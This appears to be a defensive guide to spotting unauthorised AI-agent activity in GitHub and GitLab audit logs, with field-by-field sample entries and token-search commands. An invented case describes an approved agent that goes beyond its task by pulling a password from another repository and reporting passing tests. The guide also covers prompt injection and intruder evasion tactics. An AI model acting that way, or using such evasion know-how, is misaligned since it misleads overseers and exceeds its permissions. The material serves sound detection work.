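# Detecting unauthorised activity by AI agents in code-hosting audit logs

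## What an audit log records, and what counts as unauthorised activity by an agent

A code-hosting service is a website where organisations store source code and their developers work on it together. GitHub and GitLab, two widely used services, each keep an audit log that records who did what and when, with one entry per event. Security teams search these logs for intruders, and some of the activity they now find comes from AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools. An agent may belong to the organisation, one of its employees or an intruder, and its log entries can look much the same in each case.

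Code-hosting services store code in repositories. A repository holds a project's files and their earlier versions, which a program named Git tracks. Cloning a repository copies it, including its history, to another machine, and pushing sends changes back. Organisations also use these services for more than code. GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization* lists event categories for teams and their members, software packages, billing, connections to outside applications, and workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs to test, build and release software. Workflows often need passwords and keys for other systems, such as a cloud account or a database, and developers sometimes leave such secrets in the code by mistake. Someone who can read the repositories may therefore get into other systems, and someone who can change a workflow may be able to change the software the organisation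 ships to its customers.

GitHub's audit log lets administrators review activity in an organisation. Each entry is named after a category and an operation, such as `repo.create` for creating a repository. According to GitHub's *What are audit logs?*, an entry lists the account that acted, any account affected, the organisation, the repository, the country and the time. For actions outside the website, it also shows how the client logged in. GitHub keeps most entries for 180 days, but keeps Git events, which include clones and pushes, for only seven. A company that learns of a theft two weeks later will therefore find no record of the clone unless it has been saving copies of the log elsewhere.

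The audit log records only actions on the service. GitHub notes that it leaves out, for example, prompts a user sends from their own machine to Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. An administrator can see that an agent proposed a code change, but has to look elsewhere to find out what someone asked it to do.

### How software gets in

A person normally works in a browser session. They sign in with a password or a passkey, and the browser then stores a cookie, a small piece of data that keeps them signed in as they move between pages. Software more often uses Git directly, or the API (application programming interface), a set of web addresses where a program can request data or make changes. Both Git and the API require a credential to reach anything private.

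The simplest credential is a personal access token, a secret string that lets software act as a particular user. GitHub has an older "classic" kind and a newer "fine-grained" kind that its owner can limit to chosen repositories and permissions. When a user approves an application, the application receives an OAuth token that lets it act for that user. A GitHub App is an application that an organisation installs, and it can act for a user or under its own identity. When it acts under its own identity, it uses a short-lived installation token. An SSH key has a private half, which stays on the client's machine, and a public half, which GitHub stores. A deploy key is an SSH key that GitHub attaches to a single repository instead of to a person's account.

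GitHub publishes a reference list of these credentials, with their lifetimes and what each belongs to. The table draws on it and adds the browser session.

| Credential | What it belongs to | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Browser session | The person who signed in | Usually until two weeks of inactivity |
| Personal access token (classic) | A user account | Until revoked, or after a year without use |
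| Personal access token (fine-grained) | A user account | Up to a year, or no expiry |
| OAuth token | A user account | Long-lived |
| GitHub App token, acting for a user | A user account | 8 hours |
| GitHub App installation token | The installed app | 1 hour |
| SSH key | A user account | Long-lived |
| Deploy key | One repository | Long-lived |
| Built-in workflow token | One run of a workflow | The length of the job |

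Most of the credentials in the table belong to a user account, and several of these last for months or years. A thief who copies one has plenty of time to use it, and their actions will appear under the user's name.

An agent can also control a browser and click through pages as a person would. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation (a body that develops login standards), warns that such agents bypass the access controls services have built around their APIs. They probably also leave less evidence on GitHub, because GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* documents login details only for actions outside the web interface.

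### Why the account name settles little

If an entry names a developer's account and the client logged in with her personal access token, the entry shows that some client presented her token, but not that she performed the action herself. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes such tokens as being for access "on behalf of yourself", and a token can do what its owner can do, within any limits set on it. When Git asks for a username and password on the command line, the user enters the token as the password, and GitHub authenticates the token without checking the username.

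An audit log shows a user's name whether her token was used by a script she wrote, an agent she installed or a stranger who copied it. From the name, the security team can tell whose credential to revoke and whom to call, but not who or what used it.

South treats this as a design fault. Agents now "often act indistinguishably from users", and he wants explicit delegation instead, in which an agent proves that a particular user has given it specific, limited authority and remains distinguishable from that user. GitHub has moved partly in this direction by labelling some agents' events as agent activity, and it advises organisations to use GitHub Apps rather than personal tokens for long-lived integrations. But a personal access token does not require its holder to declare whether it is a person or an agent.

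Standards bodies are at an early stage in working out how to identify agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, propose a project on how access systems could tell agents from people and link an agent's actions to its own identity. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a talk by one of its authors, Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's first phase would exclude agents that come from outside the organisation and from untrusted sources. That is a sensible way to start, but it leaves out the agent a security team fears most, and an intruder's agent would have no reason to identify itself anyway.

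### What an analyst looks at besides the name

Other traces can narrow down the source of a request. A client usually sends a user agent, which is text that names the program and its version. Browsers and Git send different text, though a client can be set to send anything. Each request also comes from an IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. The address belongs to a network whose operator has an autonomous system number, or ASN. An analyst can look up the ASN to distinguish a household broadband line from a rented server, even when the exact address is new.

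Audit log events mean little without a baseline, which is a record of what is normal for an account, a token or a whole organisation. For example, activity from a rented server is alarming for a developer who has only ever worked from home, but ordinary for a build system that runs in a data centre. Large organisations usually compare new events with the baseline in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from many sources and runs detection rules on them. GitHub recommends sending the audit log to a SIEM to keep long-term history and get alerts on unusual activity.

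Detection rules catch only activity that someone anticipated. Threat hunting complements them. An analyst starts with a stated hypothesis, for example that someone is using a stolen token to copy private repositories, and searches the logs for signs of it without waiting for an alert.

### Was it software, and was it allowed?

Whether activity is automated and whether it is unauthorised are separate questions that are easily confused. An analyst who sees three hundred requests in a minute can be fairly sure that a program made them, but they may not be an attack. Code-hosting services have a lot of legitimate automation, such as build systems that clone repositories all day and programs that check for outdated libraries at night. Activity can also be unauthorised without being automated, as when an intruder signs in with a stolen password and reads private code at human speed.

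The two questions also depend on different evidence. The log contains a good deal of evidence about whether software or a person made the requests, such as the kind of credential, the user agent, and the number and spacing of requests. It is harder to tell whether the software was an AI agent or an ordinary script, since both send the same kinds of request. The log contains less evidence about whether the activity was permitted, and "authorised" has two meanings here. In the technical sense, a request is authorised if the credential carries the necessary rights. GitHub checks this every time, so a thief who clones a private repository with a stolen credential has passed the check. A security team wants to know whether the organisation, or the person whose credential it was, agreed to the activity. They usually have to find that out from a policy, a work ticket or the token's owner.

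*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction between three things a service should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that the agent has permission for the specific actions. An entry made with a personal access token mainly identifies the human, by naming the token's owner, and even that identification is reliable only if nobody has stolen the token.

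### Three situations

In an invented example, Dana, a developer at Harrow Freight, created a classic personal access token two years ago for a small script that fetches a report every night. The token can read every private repository that she can.

An outsider uses malicious software on Dana's laptop to steal the token, then gives it to an agent with the instruction to find passwords. The agent lists the repositories through the API, clones those whose names suggest servers or payments, and searches the copies. The log shows Dana's account at three in the morning, on the network of a hosting company Harrow Freight has never used, reading repositories she has never opened. The activity is plainly unauthorised, and comparing it with a good baseline gives several chances to detect it. A careful thief can remove some of those chances by working in office hours, using a connection in Dana's own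 city, and sending the same user agent as her script.

Misuse of the same token is much harder to detect if Dana herself gives it to an agent. Suppose she installs a coding agent that her employer has not approved and pastes the token into its settings. The agent works from her laptop, on her usual network, during her working day, mostly in repositories that she uses. Perhaps only the user-agent string and the pace of activity are new. Whether this is unauthorised depends on Harrow Freight's rules, because Dana agreed to it and her employer did not. Even if nobody meant any harm, a program the company has never examined is now reading its private code, with all the permissions of a token created for another purpose.

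This second kind of case may well be the most common, though the published figures are weak. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026) reports that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work tasks, and notes that agents can inherit permissions. According to SecurityBrief UK, the figure comes from a Microsoft-commissioned survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals. They are not representative of employees in general, and the figure covers all work tasks, not only coding. The survey suggests that the use of unsanctioned agents is widespread, but it is weak evidence of how widespread.

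According to GitHub, an organisation's owners cannot directly see individual classic tokens, although they can bar them altogether. Owners can see and revoke fine-grained tokens, and can require approval for them. That approval covers access to certain repositories but does not tie the token to one program.

In the remaining case, Harrow Freight has done everything properly. It has approved an agent, installed it as a GitHub App under its own name, and given it read and write access to the accounts department's twelve repositories. Someone asks the agent to update a library in the invoicing repository. The tests fail because they need a database password. The agent searches the other repositories, finds a password in one of them, copies it into the invoicing code and reports that the tests pass. Every log entry shows the right app using a valid installation token from the usual network, in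 a repository it is allowed to use. No one stole anything, but the agent went beyond its task, and the audit log does not record what that task was.

An outside attacker can also cause unauthorised activity through prompt injection, by planting instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a bug report. The agent then follows them as if its user had written them. *AI Identity* (2026) makes the general point that a credential can show which model is running and that a trusted operator issued it, but not that the agent is carrying out what its principal (the person or organisation it works for) intends. After the attacker takes control, the token is still correctly signed and every check still passes.

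Agent developers have encountered the milder form, in which no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not caught. An organisation in Harrow Freight's position can protect itself partly through how it sets up the agent. Limiting the app to the invoicing repository makes any attempt to read another one fail. If the app can reach twelve repositories, someone has to compare the log with a record of the job to notice a permitted read that had nothing to do with it.

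## One API request and one clone in GitHub's log, field by field

The thief in the first Harrow Freight example used Dana's token to list repositories through the API and then cloned some of them. GitHub logs an API call as an `api.request` event and a clone as a `git.clone` event. *Événements du journal d’audit pour votre entreprise*, the French edition of GitHub's event list for enterprise customers, lists the fields each event can contain. The two entries below use those field names with invented values, except for the token hash, which is a sample from GitHub's documentation. They omit several fields, mostly those that repeat the account or the organisation as a number. Neither event's list has a field for the IP address, so `actor_ip` comes from the sample entries in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for enterprise audit logs*.

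In the API request, a client reads the commit history (the list of saved changes) of a private repository:

```json
{
  "@timestamp": 1789355231482,
  "action": "api.request",
  "actor": "dana-harrow",
  "actor_is_bot": false,
  "actor_ip": "203.0.113.45",
  "user_agent": "python-requests/2.32.3",
  "programmatic_access_type": "Personal access token (classic)",
  "hashed_token": "EH4L8o6PfCqipALbL+QT62lyqUtnI7ql0SPbkaQnjv8",
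  "token_id": 771204518,
  "token_scopes": "repo",
  "org": "harrow-freight",
  "repo": "harrow-freight/payments-server",
  "public_repo": false,
  "request_method": "GET",
  "route": "/repositories/:repository_id/commits",
  "url_path": "/repositories/5120447/commits",
  "query_string": "per_page=100",
  "status_code": 200,
  "rate_limit_remaining": 4871
}
```

About two and a half minutes later, a client with the same token clones the repository:

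```json
{
  "@timestamp": 1789355388120,
  "action": "git.clone",
  "actor": "dana-harrow",
  "actor_ip": "203.0.113.45",
  "user_agent": "git/2.43.0",
  "programmatic_access_type": "Personal access token (classic)",
  "hashed_token": "EH4L8o6PfCqipALbL+QT62lyqUtnI7ql0SPbkaQnjv8",
  "token_id": 771204518,
  "token_scopes": "repo",
  "org": "harrow-freight",
  "repo": "harrow-freight/payments-server",
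  "repository_public": false,
  "transport_protocol_name": "http"
}
```

The timestamps count milliseconds from the start of 1970 and correspond to 03:07:11 and 03:09:48 UTC on 14 September 2026. Real entries may be laid out differently. GitHub's samples put the user agent inside a nested `data` object. The monitoring company Datadog calls the same field `http.useragent` in *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration and access token abuse* (2026), which describes automated scanning of its customers' GitHub organisations.

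### What the client asked for

Every API call is logged with the same `action` value, `api.request`, so other fields describe the request. `request_method` is GET when the client reads something. `url_path` is the address it requested, and `route` is the same address with a placeholder for the specific repository or user. If the thief's agent reads the commits of eighty repositories, the log contains eighty different paths but only one route. Counting requests by route makes the sweep easy to see, and the paths show which repositories it covered. Datadog's *GitHub critical resource enumeration activity via API*, a ready-made detection rule, matches paths that lead to secrets or workflows.

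Counting requests by route doesn't work for GraphQL, a query language that lets a client request almost any combination of data through a single address. The route is `/graphql` whether the client wanted one user's name or every repository in the organisation. Datadog found the heaviest concentration of scanning requests at this address. In its field list, GitHub includes `request_body`, which would contain the query, but does not explain when it fills that field in.

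`status_code` records the result of the request, and 200 means that GitHub returned the data. If a token lacks permission to read a private repository, GitHub's API normally returns 404 ("not found") to avoid revealing whether the repository exists. A run of 404s on plausible repository names suggests that the client is guessing names. The clone event has no status code, but GitHub describes it as recording that a client cloned a repository, which implies that the clone succeeded.

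The `rate_limit_remaining` field shows how many more API requests the client can make under GitHub's hourly limit. If a request logged a minute later shows 4,621, the client has used 250 requests in that minute, even if the log contains only forty of them. GitHub does not suggest using the field this way, and other programs that share the same allowance would make this count unreliable. Still, for an account that is usually quiet at three in the morning, it is an easy way to notice requests that GitHub did not log.

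Both entries show whether the repository is public, but the API request calls the field `public_repo` and the clone calls it `repository_public`. An analyst who searches clones for `public_repo:false` will find nothing and may wrongly conclude that nobody copied private code. Datadog's published searches use the correct name for each event. One also covers `repo.download_zip`, which GitHub logs when someone downloads a repository as a compressed archive. A thief who needs only the current files can download them this way without triggering a `git.clone` event.

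### The account and its credential

GitHub sets `actor` to the name of the token's owner, here Dana. GitHub's list does not define `actor_is_bot`, but the field presumably marks accounts that belong to software, such as a GitHub App acting under its own identity. If so, a program using Dana's token would get `false`, as in the API request above. The clone event lacks this field, and neither event has `actor_is_agent`, GitHub's label for agents it recognises. The absence of `actor_is_agent` from a clone event is therefore not evidence that a person typed the command.

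The credential fields are more informative. `hashed_token` is the SHA-256 hash of the token, and it is the same in both entries, so the same token made both requests. Without this field, an analyst would know only that both requests used Dana's account. `token_scopes` lists what a classic token allows, and the `repo` scope covers all the private repositories that Dana can use. A fine-grained token has separate permissions instead of scopes, so its `token_scopes` field may be empty. GitHub's guide to token data explains these two fields and the token type but not `token_id`, which is presumably GitHub's internal number for the token.

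Git events have included the credential's hash and type only since 2023, when GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* announced a public beta covering personal access tokens, OAuth tokens, SSH keys and deploy keys. With these fields, an organisation can tell which of a developer's credentials was used for a clone.

The current guide lists personal access tokens, OAuth tokens and GitHub Apps as having token data, but it does not mention SSH keys or deploy keys. The documentation source from September 2023 (GitHub, 2023) includes both, but only in certain editions of the guide, so GitHub has not necessarily dropped them. An organisation can check whether its own log has token data for SSH keys by cloning a test repository with one and looking at the entry.

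The guide describes `programmatic_access_type` as the type of authentication and does not list its possible values. Three of them appear as exact text in published searches. Datadog's searches contain the values for both kinds of personal access token, and *First Occurrence GitHub Event for a Personal Access Token (PAT)*, a rule from the search and security software company Elastic, contains the one for OAuth tokens. The table lists these values beside the prefixes that GitHub says each kind of token starts with.

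| Credential | The token begins with | Text in `programmatic_access_type` |
|---|---|---|
| Personal access token (classic) | `ghp_` | Personal access token (classic) |
| Personal access token (fine-grained) | `github_pat_` | Fine-grained personal access token |
| OAuth token | `gho_` | OAuth access token |
| GitHub App token, acting for a user | `ghu_` | Not in GitHub's guide or these searches |
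| GitHub App installation token | `ghs_` | Not in GitHub's guide or these searches |
| SSH key or deploy key | No prefix | Not in GitHub's guide or these searches |

A security team can find the remaining values by grouping a week of its events by this field. A rule that compares whole strings ignores any type it doesn't list, so the exact wording matters. Elastic's rule has "personal access token" in its title, but its query matches only fine-grained personal access tokens and OAuth tokens, so Dana's classic token would not trigger it.

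The token type also matches the `http` in the clone entry, because personal access tokens work with Git over HTTPS but not over SSH. If the thief later switches to an SSH key, both the type and the hash will change.

### The user agent

The client sets the user agent, and GitHub logs it but cannot verify it. By default, Git sends `git/` followed by its version number over HTTPS, but a user can change this with the `http.userAgent` setting.

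Many intruders do not disguise their user agents. Datadog lists 25 suspicious ones from the scanning it tracked, including `repo-dumper`, an obvious name for a tool that copies repositories. Others, such as `GitHubAnalytics/1.5`, sound like ordinary reporting tools. The user agent in the API request above would attract even less attention, because `python-requests` is the default name that a popular Python library sends. If Dana's nightly script uses the same library, the thief's user agent differs from the script's by at most a version number.

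A coding agent's name may not appear in the log. The agent often gets a repository by running `git clone` in a terminal, as a developer would, and the log entry then names Git. If it writes a short script to call the API, the entry names whichever library the script used. GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, and GitHub's MCP server make their own API requests and can include their own names in those requests. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect language models to outside tools.) Both have public source code, where a security team can look up the text they send.

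For other tools, and for agents that call several programs, a test is more reliable. The team gives the agent a new token, asks it to read and clone a private test repository, then searches the log for that token's hash. The results show every user-agent string this version of the agent produced during the task. They need updating when the tool changes, and they are more useful for recognising approved agents than hostile ones, because an intruder can copy any of the strings.

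### The IP address and its network

GitHub observes the IP address from which a client connects. An intruder cannot simply supply a false address, because GitHub sends its replies there and the client needs to receive them. But an intruder can choose where to connect from, for instance by renting a server or routing traffic through somebody else's home connection. If malware on Dana's laptop sent the requests, the log would show her usual address.

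Neither event's field list includes an ASN. The customer works it out from the IP address, or has its SIEM do so automatically. Networks announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can deliver traffic to, and public databases collect these announcements. The analyst finds the smallest announced block that contains the address, then reads off the ASN of the network that announced it. For example, the address 203.0.113.45 is in the block 203.0.113.0/24, which runs from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255. If AS64500 announced that block, looking up AS64500 in a registry gives the operator's name. (These numbers are reserved for examples.) The analyst uses the smallest block because a large carrier may announce a wide range while one of its customers announces part of that range as its own network. Blocks also move between networks, so for an old event the analyst needs announcements from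 the date of the event.

If the operator is a hosting company, that suggests the request came from software on a server, but approved software runs on servers too. Suppose Harrow Freight's build systems and other approved tools send 45,000 API requests a day from hosting companies, and the thief's agent sends 300. A search for requests from hosting companies would return 45,300, of which only 0.7% are the thief's, so nearly every alert would be about the company's own automation.

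The ASN is much more informative when combined with the token. If Dana's token had previously appeared only on her home broadband, all 300 requests would stand out, even if Harrow Freight's build system rented servers from the same hosting company. Elastic's *First Occurrence of IP Address For GitHub Personal Access Token (PAT)* (2023) similarly combines the token hash with the IP address. Developers' home IP addresses change often, though, so comparing networks instead of exact addresses avoids some false alarms.

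Some logs contain no IP addresses. GitHub's 2023 documentation calls the source address optional, and GitHub's *企業向け監査ログイベント*, the Japanese edition of the event list for companies that run GitHub on their own servers, lists separate events for turning the display of addresses on and off. An administrator has to turn it on before an incident for the addresses to be available when the investigation starts. The event for turning it off, `business.disable_source_ip_disclosure`, is worth an alert because an intruder with administrator rights might change the setting to hide.

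Even with the setting on, what GitHub records seems to depend on what the client requested. According to Datadog, GitHub captures the address when someone reaches a private resource, but leaves the location blank for events on resources outside the organisation. Those events still include the account and the type of token. An analyst may therefore have good evidence about a theft of private code but much less about the scanning that came before it.

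### What an intruder can change

The table ranks the fields by how easily someone with a stolen token could alter them, starting with the easiest.

| Field | Where the value comes from | What an intruder can do |
|---|---|---|
| `user_agent` | The client writes it | Send any text |
| `@timestamp` | GitHub's clock | Choose the hour and the pace |
| `actor_ip`, and the ASN | GitHub observes the address; the customer looks up the ASN | Connect from another network |
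| `route`, `url_path`, `repo` | The request itself | Ask for less, or for something else |
| `actor`, `hashed_token`, `token_id`, `programmatic_access_type`, `token_scopes` | GitHub looks up the credential | Use a different credential |
| `status_code`, `public_repo`, `repository_public` | GitHub reports the result and the repository's setting | Change the setting, if the token allows it |

The user agent is the only field an intruder can falsify outright. An intruder can choose which path to request or which network to connect from, but the log records those choices accurately. For example, cloning the payments repository always puts its name in the clone entry.

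An intruder whose stolen fine-grained token has the right permissions could use it to add an SSH key to the account. According to GitHub's reference on credentials, that key would continue to work even after an organisation's owner revoked the token. A search for the token's hash would not find clones made with the key, so an analyst who has found one stolen token should also look for new keys on the same account.

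A field that is hard to fake may not show who was acting. The token hash is nearly impossible to fake, but it is the same for Dana, her script and the thief. An unfamiliar user agent may be the first thing that makes somebody investigate, even though user agents are trivial to fake. A reasonable analyst uses the easily faked fields to find suspicious activity and the hard-to-fake ones to establish how much was done with each credential.

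### Searching for a leaked token

Suppose someone finds Dana's token in a public file, and Harrow Freight wants to know what anyone has done with it. Because the log contains only hashes, the analyst first has to hash the leaked token. GitHub's guide gives this command for macOS and Linux, with the real token in place of `TOKEN`:

```
echo -n TOKEN | openssl dgst -sha256 -binary | base64
```

The `-n` stops `echo` from adding a line break, which would change the hash. `openssl` calculates the 32-byte SHA-256 hash, and `base64` encodes it as 44 characters, the last of which is an equals sign used as padding. GitHub's sample hash has 43 characters and no equals sign, so a search that finds nothing may succeed if the equals sign is removed.

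The guide's script for PowerShell, a Windows command line, writes the hash as 64 hexadecimal digits instead of base64. Both forms represent the same hash, but a text search for one will not find the other. GitHub's sample search uses base64, so someone who starts in PowerShell probably has to convert the result first.

The analyst then enters the field name in the audit log's search box, with the hash in quotation marks:

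```
hashed_token:"EH4L8o6PfCqipALbL+QT62lyqUtnI7ql0SPbkaQnjv8"
```

The same phrase works through GitHub's REST API, which gives each kind of data its own address, if the analyst first replaces characters that have a special meaning in web addresses. For example, the plus sign in the sample becomes `%2B`.

This search may leave out clones, which are usually what the company most wants to know about. GitHub warned in its 2023 documentation that searches by token returned no Git events, on the website or through the REST API, and told customers to export those events instead. The current guide omits the warning, but only some editions included it in 2023, as with the passages on SSH keys, so its absence does not show that the search now returns Git events.

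Downloading all the Git events and searching the copy for the hash is safer. The REST API leaves out Git events unless the request includes `include=git` or `include=all`. It returns at most 100 events at a time, so a busy organisation needs a script to fetch successive pages. GitHub keeps Git events for only seven days, so if the clone took place on 14 September and the analyst starts work on 22 September, the clone event is no longer available.

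An analyst may also start with a suspicious log entry and no token. GitHub will revoke a classic token for anyone who submits its value, even without logging in, but the log contains only a hash, which cannot be turned back into the token. The analyst therefore has to ask Dana to delete the token. If the company enforces single sign-on, meaning that employees reach GitHub through a central company login, an administrator can also withdraw the token's access to the organisation.

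### What GitHub leaves out

`api.request` events appear only in log streams, not in the audit log on GitHub's website. An administrator who sets up a stream must also turn on API request events separately. Even then, GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* says that the stream is limited to "security relevant endpoints" (an endpoint is an API address together with the operation it performs), without naming them. Some of a thief's requests may therefore be missing even from a correctly configured stream.

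It is less clear whether a stream includes requests for public data. In February 2023, GitHub offered the events to a few customers so that they could study API use on their private repositories (*API requests are available via audit log streaming*). GitHub said a later public beta with the same name covered private repositories and internal ones, which are open to everyone in the enterprise but nobody outside it. When the feature became generally available, GitHub said in *Audit log streaming of API requests is generally available* that streams would omit requests to public repositories. Yet Datadog reported in July 2026 that most of the scanning requests it saw were for public data.

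The two statements may both be true. GitHub may well still omit requests to public repositories while streaming requests for public information about organisations and their members. Datadog lists nine common routes in this scanning. One is `/graphql`, and the other eight return information about an organisation or a user, such as an organisation's repositories or the accounts a user follows. None of these eight returns the contents of a particular repository.

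There are also signs that GitHub has widened the coverage. Its current event list describes `api.request` as covering any resource the enterprise owns, which would include its public repositories. The event also has a `public_repo` field, which would be of little use if it were always false. Datadog's search for stolen private data filters on that field, which would be unnecessary if every entry had the same value. The current streaming instructions do not mention public repositories.

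Requests for public data reach streams in 2026, but it is uncertain whether requests to public repositories do. A customer can test its own stream by using a new token to read a file from one of its public repositories and then searching for the token's hash. A missing entry would not be conclusive, because the endpoint might not count as security relevant, so it helps to send the same request to a private repository and compare the results. Until a customer has done this, it should not treat a lack of entries for a public repository as a sign that nobody has been scanning it.

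### How GitLab records a clone

GitLab can also stream an event when someone clones a repository, but it records different details. In one example from GitLab's *Audit event schema and examples*, a client uses a deploy key to copy data over SSH. The event lists the key's name, the client's IP address, the project and the protocol. Its `action` is `git-upload-pack`, the program that sends repository data to a client. That program handles clones, fetches (which download only new changes) and pulls (which also merge them into the client's copy), so the action alone does not show whether the client took the whole repository.

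The amount of data transferred helps to distinguish a routine update from a full copy. GitLab records the bytes sent to the client and the bytes received from it, which in the example are 1,048,576 and 2,048. A build system that updates its copy every hour normally downloads a little at a time, so a sudden transfer of several hundred megabytes with the same key suggests a full copy. GitHub's field list for `git.clone` has no byte counts. GitHub logs clones and fetches under different names, but an analyst cannot tell from the entry how much data the client downloaded.

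GitHub's entry identifies the credential more precisely than GitLab's. GitLab's example gives the author type as `DeployKey` but has no hash of the key and no user agent, so two programs that share a key and a network would look alike. According to GitLab's *Audit event schema*, GitLab does not capture these events for people who are not signed in, such as when someone downloads a public project.

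## How GitHub and GitLab label known agents, and how researchers find unlabelled ones

GitHub labels some log events as the work of an AI agent, but not the API request or the clone above. The labels cover agents that run through GitHub, chiefly Copilot cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers after a user gives it a task. An agent on a developer's laptop may leave other traces, such as a settings file in the repository, and researchers have used these to estimate how common such agents are. A company can search its own repositories for the same traces.

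### One pull request, from log entry to commit

Suppose Dana asks Copilot to update a library in Harrow Freight's invoicing repository. Copilot starts a session, which is one run of the agent on one task. It saves its changes as commits, each with a short message, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the commits that a colleague can review. The log entry for the pull request might look like this, with GitHub's field names and invented values:

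```json
{
  "@timestamp": 1789555325310,
  "action": "pull_request.create",
  "actor": "Copilot",
  "actor_is_agent": true,
  "agent_session_id": "7c1e02ab-5d34-4f0b-9a6e-2b8f6c1d9e47",
  "user": "dana-harrow",
  "org": "harrow-freight",
  "repo": "harrow-freight/invoicing"
}
```

Here `actor` is Copilot, whereas it was Dana when a client used Dana's token. Dana appears in `user`, the field for the person who started the work. To find everything Dana did or asked Copilot to do, an analyst has to search both fields.

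`actor_is_agent` is always true for agent events. `agent_session_id` identifies the session, but appears only when a session caused the event. GitHub also logs an `agent_session.task` event when a session starts, finishes or fails, according to GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available*. An analyst can use these events to see when the agent was working, even if it never opened a pull request.

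On GitHub's website, the filter `actor:Copilot` lists Copilot's events from the last 180 days. It would probably leave out the third-party agents that some companies also use through GitHub. The audit log view on GitHub's agents page includes both Copilot and third-party agents, and a search for `actor_is_agent` in a SIEM should too.

An analyst needs the session record to find out what the agent did. GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise* directs administrators to a list that covers only sessions from the last 24 hours. They can narrow the list by status, repository or the user who started the session, using filters described in GitHub's *Discover and manage agent activity with new session filters* (2026).

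For an older session, the analyst can start from the commits. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* explains that each commit has Copilot as its author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. The commit message also contains an `Agent-Logs-Url` line with a permanent link to the session's full log. An analyst who finds a suspicious line of code can look up the commit that added it and follow the link to see why Copilot made the change.

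Git lets anyone put any author name on a commit, so an intruder could make a commit appear to come from Copilot. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), Copilot now digitally signs all its commits, and GitHub marks them "Verified". An intruder could copy the name and the link, but the signature is harder to imitate.

Some teams "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which replaces its commits with a single new one. The new commit's message may lack the link to the session log, but the analyst can usually find the original commits on the pull request's page.

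### The session stream GitHub previewed in July 2026

Copilot also runs on developers' own machines, in a command-line tool called Copilot CLI and in code editors such as Visual Studio Code. In July 2026, GitHub began offering some customers a separate stream of session data from the cloud agent, Copilot CLI, Visual Studio Code, Visual Studio and partner editors such as those from JetBrains and Eclipse. The stream includes prompts, which the audit log leaves out, as well as responses and tool calls (the model's instructions to run a command, read a file or use another tool).

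Each record in the stream holds either a request to Copilot or a response from it. According to GitHub, the record has these fields:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `type` | Request or response |
| `user_id`, `enterprise_id` | The user and the enterprise, as numbers |
| `endpoint` | The address within Copilot's API |
| `body` | The text of the request or response |
| `@timestamp` | The time in milliseconds |
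| `truncated` | True if GitHub shortened the body to fit a 1 MB limit |
| `event_id`, `github_request_id` | Identifiers for the record and the request |

The list has no field for the session or the repository. Unless the body includes them, an analyst who starts from the invoicing pull request has to match records by Dana's user number and the time. That is easy if she ran one session that morning, but harder if she had three open at once. Requests in long sessions may also exceed the size limit, because agents often resend the earlier conversation with each request.

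The preview is open to enterprises with Enterprise Managed Users, where the company creates and controls its employees' GitHub accounts, and to those with data residency, where GitHub stores the company's data in a chosen region. An administrator has to turn it on. The company can stream the records to its SIEM or to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service. An administrator can also download records through the REST API, but only those from the last 48 hours, so a company that does not stream them has two days to notice a problem.

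The prompts and responses may contain private code and perhaps pasted passwords. A company that collects them in its SIEM should limit who can search them, because an intruder there could steal this data.

### GitLab's dashboard and the software behind it

GitLab also runs its own agents on its Duo Agent Platform. Its AI Governance Dashboard, in beta in October 2026, shows these agents alongside Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, which run on developers' machines. GitLab says the dashboard counts agents, sessions and tool calls over the past seven or 30 days, and shows which developers and projects were involved. It is available on GitLab's two paid plans, Premium and Ultimate.

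For each GitLab Duo session, an owner can see the prompt, the model, the tools the agent called, the MCP servers it used and the project it changed. The owner can download this record as evidence or stream the events to a SIEM system. GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* lists events such as `ai_user_input_received` for a prompt and `ai_tool_invoked` for a tool call.

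These records depend on settings that a customer should check before an incident. GitLab's *Audit AI events* says that GitLab does not store the events by default but can stream them even when storage is off. The events come from the AI Gateway, the server that connects GitLab's agents to language models. A customer that runs its own gateway must configure it to forward the events, or none will appear in the dashboard.

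Claude Code, Cursor and Codex do not run inside GitLab, so software on each developer's machine has to report what they do. The command `glab govern setup` installs hooks, which are small programs that Claude Code runs at set points in its work. With an extra option, it also sets up a background job that sends Cursor and Codex sessions every 30 minutes.

Coverage of these agents is new and depends on the developer's cooperation. In GitLab 19.4 the dashboard was limited to Duo agents, and GitLab's developers planned to add the others in 19.5, according to *Scope AI Governance dashboard filters to DAP for the limited beta*. A demonstration in GitLab's *Add connected agents to AI governance metrics* counts agents by registered machine, so agents on an unregistered laptop would presumably not be counted. An early version of the setup command, described in GitLab's *feat: add AI Agent Identity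 scaffolding*, asked the developer for permission before writing the hooks to a settings file in their home folder, and stopped if they refused. A developer who agreed could presumably delete the hooks later.

The dashboard therefore shows which tools willing employees use. It would not show a thief's agent, because a thief has no reason to install the hooks. An analyst could still compare the dashboard with the audit log. If Dana's account makes hundreds of requests while none of her registered agents is running, some other software is using her credentials. For Cursor and Codex, the analyst should wait at least half an hour before concluding this, because their sessions reach the dashboard late.

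### An agent on a laptop with its owner's token

The second Harrow Freight example is the harder test for these labels. Dana gives her own token to a coding agent her employer has not approved. Suppose the agent is Claude Code and it opens a pull request through GitHub's API.

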